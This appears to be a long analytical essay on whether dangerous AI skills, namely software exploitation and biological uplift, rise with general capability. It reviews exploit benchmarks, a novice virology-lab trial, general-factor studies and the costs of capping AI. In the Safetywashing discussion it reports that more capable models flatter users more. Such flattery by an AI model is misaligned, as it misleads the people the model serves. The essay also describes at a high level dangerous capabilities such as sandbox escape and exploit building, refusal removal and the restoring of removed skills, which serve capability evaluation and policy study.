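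AISI's results confirm the ability but do not show where it came from. The public has only Anthropic's statement about that, and the word "explicitly" leaves room for a good deal of indirect training. Public writing about software includes vulnerability reports, corrected code, published exploits and solutions to hacking contests, and a model trained on a wide range of text will learn from these even if nobody sets out to teach it hacking. Training on programming tasks also rewards a model for working out why a program crashes. Anthropic could therefore be honest even if the skill depends on a fairly small body of security material that a developer could have left out.

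Since April, OpenAI has trained a special version of Astra to find and exploit flaws. This suggests that deliberate training adds something that general ability does not, although part of the effect may come from removing refusals. Anthropic has also limited Mythos 5.2's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, so it evidently believes that it can hold back at least some skills while the rest improve.

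### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Models' abilities to find software flaws and to exploit them have improved at different speeds. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced a model that was very good at both.

Two tests published soon afterwards, mostly by university researchers, directly measure a model's ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report how Anthropic's models did in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. In ExploitGym, a model gets the code of a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to turn this into an attack. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and keeps its protections switched on. The table also includes CyberGym, an older test in which a model only has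 to trigger a flaw from a description.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 flaws) | Triggering the flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Running unauthorised code on the target | 15 flaws | 157 flaws |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Running any code the attacker likes inside V8 | 0 flaws | 21 flaws |

Success at triggering flaws rose by about a quarter on CyberGym, while success at exploiting them rose about tenfold on ExploitGym. CyberGym may understate the gain in triggering, because the best models were already close to its maximum score. But Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern within ExploitBench. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of V8's sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did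 better on the Firefox test once the testers removed the two most promising flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the right flaws but wasted its effort on them because it could not exploit them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index and compares each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview, a model from April, scored about as well as the trend predicted for November, which put it about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

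The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public test of this skill that was still hard enough for the best models, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model for such searches, and people who search much more will find more flaws even with the same tool. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

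For a short time in early 2026, the best models were good at the skill defenders need most but poor at building exploits, the skill attackers need most. The useful ability had advanced ahead of the dangerous one, with no public sign that a developer had tried to separate them. The ability to build exploits also helped defenders. Epoch AI thinks users saw few false alarms from Mythos Preview partly because the model can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it.

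The 7-month figure does not show that hacking ran ahead of *general* ability, because it refers to a cyber trend. General ability may have jumped as well. Anthropic reports that its index of general ability began rising faster with Mythos Preview, though the size of the change varied a good deal with the data and method. It attributes the change to particular advances by human researchers. If both abilities jumped, the cyber result fits Anthropic's account of hacking ability as a by-product. Finding out whether hacking ran ahead would take cyber and general indexes built in the same way for the same models.

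The scale of such an index also depends on its builders' choices. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as going from 85 to 100. Converting a gap into months makes it easier to understand, but a trend that is straight on one scale would be curved on another.

In Epoch AI's analysis, an early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, while the version that Anthropic's partners received scored much higher. This large change in one model's dangerous ability late in its development may matter more than the 7 months. The index covers only cyber tests, so it doesn't show whether the model's other abilities improved as much over the same period.

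Mythos Preview's ability to automate AI research also lagged. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for this ability, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview did very well on research tasks with a clear goal and a quick way to check the answer, but it did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. The gap may be closing quickly if Anthropic's later figures for how much of its research Claude leads are right.

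### One general factor in test scores

Hacking may be tied to ability in general or only to programming. To find out, researchers have compared the scores of many models on many tests. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single number for each model, called a *general factor*, will predict most of its scores. Psychologists developed this idea to study human intelligence.

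Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied it to the language models of the time. They collected scores on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. They then looked for the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is that sum:

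capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12).

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because they follow almost directly from how well the tests agree. If every pair among twelve tests has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share (1 + 11r) ÷ 12 of the variation. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 among their tests for chat models, which gives

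(1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.70.

The general factor is thus mostly another way of saying that the tests agree, and it does not explain why they do.

Ren and colleagues compared each safety test with the capabilities score to find out whether such tests merely measure general ability. A test of whether models recognise everyday moral norms had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability. On a test of flattery, where a higher score means less of it, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to flatter users more. Three tests of social bias had only weak correlations. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that what a model knows rises with general ability, while what it tends to do may not. If so, dangers that come from knowledge would grow with ability more reliably than dangers that come from a model's tendencies. But they warn against trusting such distinctions without measurement,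 and their own results support the warning, since two measures of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy.

Epoch AI's newer work covers more tests and more recent models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind its Capabilities Index, which places models' abilities and tests' difficulties on one scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component of scores from 39 tests behind the index accounts for about half the variation. In a separate comparison of 15 to 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on any two tests. The figure was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, though the method notes reverse these two figures, apparently by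 mistake.

Release dates could explain much of this agreement. Suppose a developer improves its models at chess and cookery each year through separate efforts, and the scores are 10 and 20 in the first year, 30 and 40 in the second, and 60 and 70 in the third. The scores are perfectly correlated even though the work on chess did not improve cookery. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide span of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Many models also lack scores on many of the tests. For its principal components, Epoch AI filled these gaps with estimates from similar models, which probably makes the scores look somewhat more alike.

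The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023: one found a single general factor, and the other found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It argues that such an analysis needs tests covering all the relevant abilities, which researchers do not yet have for AI. The twelve tests with the most weight in Epoch AI's first component cover subjects such as science, mathematics, programming and games. None tests hacking or biological weapons skills, so a general factor drawn from such tests cannot by itself show that dangerous skills belong to it.

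Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

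The second, much smaller component gives a little evidence for the contingent world. Models score higher on it if they are good at operating computers and worse at vision and hard mathematics, and the highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not claim much for it. As a better test, Epoch AI proposes finding a skill so unusual that no developer has trained for it and checking whether models' scores on it still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training.

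Mythos Preview's hacking ability could be explained whether all AI abilities rise together or only related ones do. A company that puts great effort into programming gets a model that understands programs and can attack them, whether or not it has also improved at history or chemistry. The evidence that dangerous abilities are a by-product of useful ones is therefore much stronger for closely related skills than for the whole range. A developer might be able to build a strong general model that is a poor hacker by making it a poor programmer, but few customers would want it.

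### Novices in a laboratory

With biological weapons, the dangerous ability is what a person can do with a model's help, and that can lag far behind what the model knows. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a kind that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells.

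The experimenters randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody received a protocol or advice, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

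The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

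Models of that period already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description. The models also often made mistakes with DNA sequences, and a beginner could not catch them. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

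However, the trial cannot rule out a useful amount of help. The experimenters had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but hardly anyone in either group did. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. Very roughly 300 people per group would be needed for the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder. But it lasted only eight weeks, and a patient attacker with more time might do better.

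The trial's bigger limitation here is that it covers only one point in time. It found a wide gap between the knowledge available from mid-2025 models and what a beginner could do with their help, but it did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so it cannot show whether the gap closes as general ability rises. Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models on a virus-design task without being trained for it, which suggests that at least dangerous knowledge keeps rising with general ability. The practical help models can give a beginner may rise more slowly, or may rise suddenly once they can direct laboratory robots or correct a beginner's technique by video.

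### An experiment that could decide it

Comparing models that different companies built in different ways can't show what would happen if a developer left something out of the training. That requires an experiment that changes one part of the training and keeps everything else the same. Researchers have done this for virology with fairly small models, either by filtering the training data or by confining the knowledge to modules that can be removed. They found that they could remove much of the specialist knowledge with little measured loss in other abilities. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment for hacking at the scale of the leading models.

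A developer could train models in pairs. Both members of a pair would have the same size and the same general text, and would practise the same ordinary programming tasks. One would also learn from security material, such as vulnerability reports, exploit code and hacking contests, while the other read unrelated text of the same length. Testers would then give each model a general score G and an exploit score D, using flaws that came to light only after the training data ended. Repeating this at several sizes would let them estimate

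D = a + bG + cS,

where S is 1 for a model that saw the security material and 0 for one that did not. The number b measures how much exploit skill comes with general ability alone, and c measures how much depends on the special material. If c were large and the model without the material could still find and repair flaws, a line inside AI would be cheap in this field. If c were close to zero, Anthropic's explanation would be right in a strong sense, and nobody could avoid the skill without giving up programming ability. The value of c might also shrink as models grew, because a better reasoner could work out for itself what a weaker one has to read. In that case the separation would be real but temporary.

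The testers would also have to try to restore the skill by fine-tuning the model on a modest amount of exploit code and by letting it read security papers while it works. If the skill returns after an afternoon of training, removing it would give little protection in an open-weight model, though it might still be worthwhile in one that the developer hosts.

The main obstacle is the size of model needed. Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit unaided, so a much smaller model would probably score zero whether or not it was trained on the security material, making the comparison uninformative. ExploitBench reduces this problem by also scoring 16 intermediate achievements on the way to an exploit. Even so, the experiment would probably have to run near the scale of the best models of 2026, and few companies could afford to train one twice. With a removable module, one training run would be enough.

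Companies could already publish some evidence that is easier to produce. Anthropic could run the same exploit tests and general tests on versions of Mythos saved at different points in training. Its account would gain support if exploit skill jumped during ordinary programming practice and lose support if it jumped during security exercises. Anthropic could also publish Mythos 5.2's general scores with and without the limits on AI-development skills. For biology, the natural step is a larger laboratory trial that gives some participants an older model, some a current one, and some a current model without its virology knowledge. This could show whether practical help grows with general ability and whether removing the virology knowledge reduces that help.

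## How much of AI's value would remain on the permitted side

Most families lose little from a ban on heritable editing, because somatic treatment and embryo screening meet most of their needs. People would need substitutes under a limit on AI too. Under a cap on scale, they could still use models that developers have already released, new models trained below the cap, and narrow systems built for one job. Under a limit on autonomy, they would have expert systems that leave each decision to a person, and agents too weak or too specialised to concern regulators. These substitutes would serve some users almost as well as the restricted systems would, but would serve others badly.

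### Aguirre's estimate

Aguirre believes that tools short of AGI can give people almost everything they want from AI, and that by stopping there "we may lose surprisingly little". He thinks people have barely begun to use the models they have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist and former DeepMind researcher, as saying that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of rapid economic growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Aguirre points out that many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or predict the behaviour of molecules, are narrow and need little computation. He argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial physicist, because human physicists would make good use of better tools.

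Webb's remark is one economist's guess, and he assumed that developers would go on improving models of GPT-4's size with "all kinds of fine-tuning". A cap on the size of training runs would allow that, but MIRI's treaty mostly would not, since it limits further training of existing models and bans research into better methods. Webb's estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much of AI's value would be lost under the treaty.

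Aguirre concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. He replies that cures would be of little use to a society that AI had thrown into war or collapse. He adds that humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. The exceptions include people who would die during the wait from diseases AGI could have cured, and their number depends on how long the wait lasts. A temporary halt can also last longer than intended. Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months in 2011 and went on to close them all.

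Aguirre also cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues. In their model, productivity and wages rise together while AI takes over parts of people's jobs, but wages collapse once AI can do too much of the work. Aguirre concludes that closing the gates would preserve both the productivity and the wages. But productivity in the model keeps rising after wages collapse, so society would give up some output to protect wages, a trade many people would gladly make.

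### The record of AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2 is the best test of how far a narrow system can go. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2021, scientists knew the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but had published only about 150,000 unique structures. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment, and DeepMind has released more than 200 million predictions for free.

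According to Aguirre, training AlphaFold took about a 100,000th of the computation used for GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so AlphaFold would have needed around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could do that much computation in a minute. AlphaFold's total is also about a fiftieth of the level at which MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, measured what scientists did with AlphaFold's predictions for about 600,000 well-studied proteins. Fewer than 7% of these already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold revealed much more about the other proteins, so Hill and Stein could compare how research on the two groups changed after 2021. Basic research, such as work on what a protein does or which diseases it affects, increased on the newly predicted proteins relative to the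 rest. Early drug research did not increase in the same way, and chemists were no more likely than before to test whether small molecules bind to the newly predicted proteins, though the data cover only three years and are noisy.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found larger effects among scientists who used AlphaFold. They submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than a comparison group in structural biology, but published only 2.5% more papers, and their laboratories published 5.1% more. Hill and Stein found that the field as a whole was determining structures at almost the same rate as before. Both results can be right if productive scientists adopted AlphaFold first, or if adopters' gains offset a decline elsewhere. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists on their earlier careers, which should reduce the bias from productive scientists adopting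 first but cannot remove it. The field-wide figure is the safer guide to how much a narrow system adds to science.

AlphaFold therefore supports Aguirre on basic biology, but it is too early to say the same of medicine. It also had the unusual advantages of a precisely defined problem and solved examples that scientists had spent decades collecting. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that AI enables progress under those conditions, which few scientific problems meet. No comparable archive exists for choosing the next experiment or working out why the last one failed.

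Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. An acknowledgement may mean that a model corrected the English or that it designed the study, so we can't tell from this figure whether biologists would miss general models or specialised ones more.

### What general models have added

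General models have done the most visible new work in mathematics and software security. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from an institute that measures AI abilities, looks for changes around January 2026 in the pace of public discoveries. It counts three problems from well-known lists that people solved with general models in 2026:

- Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. It was on a list of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998.
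- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems.
- OpenAI's Astra settled half of another problem on Green's list by constructing a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object.

METR considers three solutions weak evidence of a faster pace, but mathematicians are certainly using the models. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Monthly preprints in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July. Nobody has shown that the new papers are as valuable as the old ones.

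A cap on scale would have prevented some of this, at least for a time. Specialised systems might fill part of the gap, since Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians joining start-ups devoted to AI for mathematics. A limit on autonomy should hinder mathematicians less, because a proof is useful even if the system that wrote it can do nothing else. But Aguirre counts long unsupervised work as a form of autonomy, so a regulator would have to decide whether the rule covers a system that works on a theorem overnight.

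The increase in discoveries is much clearer in software security. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. People credited AI with finding many of these vulnerabilities, though those in curl were mostly minor.

Not all of this should count as value that a cap would destroy. Software owners need to find flaws quickly partly because attackers may soon have models that find them too. If a cap kept such models from everyone, owners would lose a powerful tool but would also need it less. They would still face human attackers and existing models.

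METR found no clear acceleration in a third field, the search for faster algorithms. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Its developers have credited a language model in only one code change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI contributed five improvements that together account for a small share of the progress. METR quotes Jerry Tworek, who remarked on how many tokens people had used on the contest for so little result.

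METR finds this puzzling, because a research team reported in January 2026 that it had advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems it tried. One explanation is that AI companies are keeping their best algorithms secret, and another is that people have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Until somebody can separate the two, the public record is a poor guide to how much algorithmic progress a limit would prevent. The record does show that people can use AI much more in a field without a matching rise in measurable results.

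### The demand for agents

A limit on autonomy would seem to give up much of AI's commercial value if customers mainly want agents, and many signs suggest that they do. *State of AI*, published by the venture capital firm a16z and the model marketplace OpenRouter, calls agentic use the fastest-growing behaviour on that marketplace. OpenRouter's chief operating officer has since said that agents are overtaking people in token use, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) relays a report from the payments company Stripe that agents make 70% of command-line requests to its systems. These firms all profit from the growth of agents, or invest in it, but they describe actual use and not just plans.

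Token counts exaggerate how much of people's work agents do. An agent rereads its instructions and tool descriptions at every step, and SaaStr notes that one agentic task can use more tokens than a hundred chats. If it used exactly a hundred times as many, agents handling about one request in a hundred would account for half of all tokens. That one request may be worth far more than a chat. Revenue would be a better measure, but companies rarely separate agentic revenue from the rest.

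Surveys of what people ask models to do also have problems, including changes in how use is classified. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of business use through its API, the interface through which other programs call its models, as automation, compared with about half of use on its Claude.ai website. By February 2026 the API share had fallen sharply, which PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* attributes to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes coding moving from the website into automated workflows during the same period.

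Automation in Anthropic's sense is also much broader than autonomy in Aguirre's. A program that uses a model to extract the totals from ten thousand invoices is automated, but the model makes no important decisions. A rule against highly autonomous expert systems would permit such work, as well as agents of modest ability, which can handle a good deal of office work.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't require the smartest model. Businesses can use cheap models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and save the expensive ones for their hardest problems. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because many large firms buy directly from OpenAI or Google, and the leading open-weight models are only months behind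 the best closed ones. Even so, customers who can choose freely are accepting somewhat less capable models to save money, which suggests that they don't value the last bit of capability very highly for everyday work.

Limiting autonomy would therefore mainly reduce AI's value for long, difficult jobs, such as rewriting a large program overnight. For these, neither an agent that needs human approval at each step nor one of modest ability is a good substitute. Companies pay heavily for such work. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* links price rises and usage limits at leading developers to demand from agents.

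### One model under a cap

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that China's Moonshot released in January 2026, gives an idea of what a cap on training compute would mean for users. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and nearly six times MIRI's proposed limit. The table compares it with other models on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

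| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Unknown | 158 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Unknown | 166 |

Kimi K2.5 scores between OpenAI's o3, which scored 147 and came out in April 2025, and GPT-5. A user limited to Kimi K2.5 in September 2026 would have been 13 to 17 months behind the best model. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 a range of 145 to 155, and its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

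A company that summarises documents or answers customers' questions would probably lose little. A mathematician would lose more, since GPT-5.4 Pro, which helped settle the problem on Green's list, scored almost ten points higher than Kimi K2.5. A security team would lose the ability to build working exploits with AI, which is largely what supporters of a cap want. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155, almost never built one.

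A user under a cap of 10²⁵ could now do better than Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, and The Decoder reports that 49 billion of the model's weights are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token, which gives

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

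That is just under the EU's line before counting any later training. In April, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored V4-Pro at 52 on its index, against 42 for V3.2, which DeepSeek had released less than five months earlier. V4-Pro took roughly twice as much compute, so better methods account for only part of the gain.

The user would lose much more under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if it applied to every model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would be over the limit. The smaller gpt-oss-20b would be under it, but it did worse in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison and would probably trail the best model by at least 25 points. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the treaty is not meant to withdraw existing models whose weights are public.

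A fixed cap on training compute blocks less of AI's value over time as training becomes more efficient. If governments had banned training above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022, nobody could have lawfully built GPT-4. By January 2026, a developer could have built a model 22 points better than GPT-4 while staying well under that limit. But Moonshot built its model without a ban in place and could learn from research that larger projects had paid for, so progress under a real ban would probably have been slower.

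The same gains weaken the cap's protection. Kimi K2.5 reached o3's level nine months later with a training run that a ban at 10²⁵ would allow. If that pattern held, the ban would delay both the benefits and the dangers of each new level of ability by roughly nine months. Regulators could lengthen the delay by lowering the cap as methods improved, but users would then wait longer for the benefits.

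### Today's models and future ones

Stopping at today's level of AI would give up a different amount of value from forgoing all later systems, though people often treat the two as one loss. Most proposals for a halt would leave existing models in use, and many of those models' benefits are still to come. AlphaFold's effect on drug research, if it comes, will have taken years. Businesses would also keep working out how to use the models, and they could run them on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than computing power. A halt that also restricted chips would give up some of that growth.

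The value lost by forgoing later systems can't be measured in the same way, because nobody has used them. Optimists expect AI to do the work of human researchers, and a trained model, unlike a person, can be copied cheaply. If they are right, the gains could be much larger than anything today's models will deliver. The evidence from mathematics suggests that this expectation has some basis, but three solved problems are too few to show how far the progress will go.

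Hill and Stein give a reason to expect less. Research has many steps, and the slow ones can hold up the whole process even if AI completes the others instantly. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, half spent on laboratory work and half on trials in patients. An AI that did the laboratory work instantly would only double the speed of development. To speed it up further, the AI would have to shorten the trials, and some of that time is spent waiting to see whether patients get better.

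The dangers of later systems are forecasts too, and like the benefits, they depend partly on how capable the systems become. Someone who expects AI to match whole teams of scientists can't assume that it will cure diseases but be unable to help design new ones. Someone who expects progress to stall has little reason to fear either a halt in development or the systems a halt would prevent. Large benefits don't always imply large dangers, or the reverse, because a very capable system might be easy to control and a mediocre one might do serious harm in the wrong hands. But people who expect one to be large and the other small need some further reason, such as a view about how hard it is to make AI safe.
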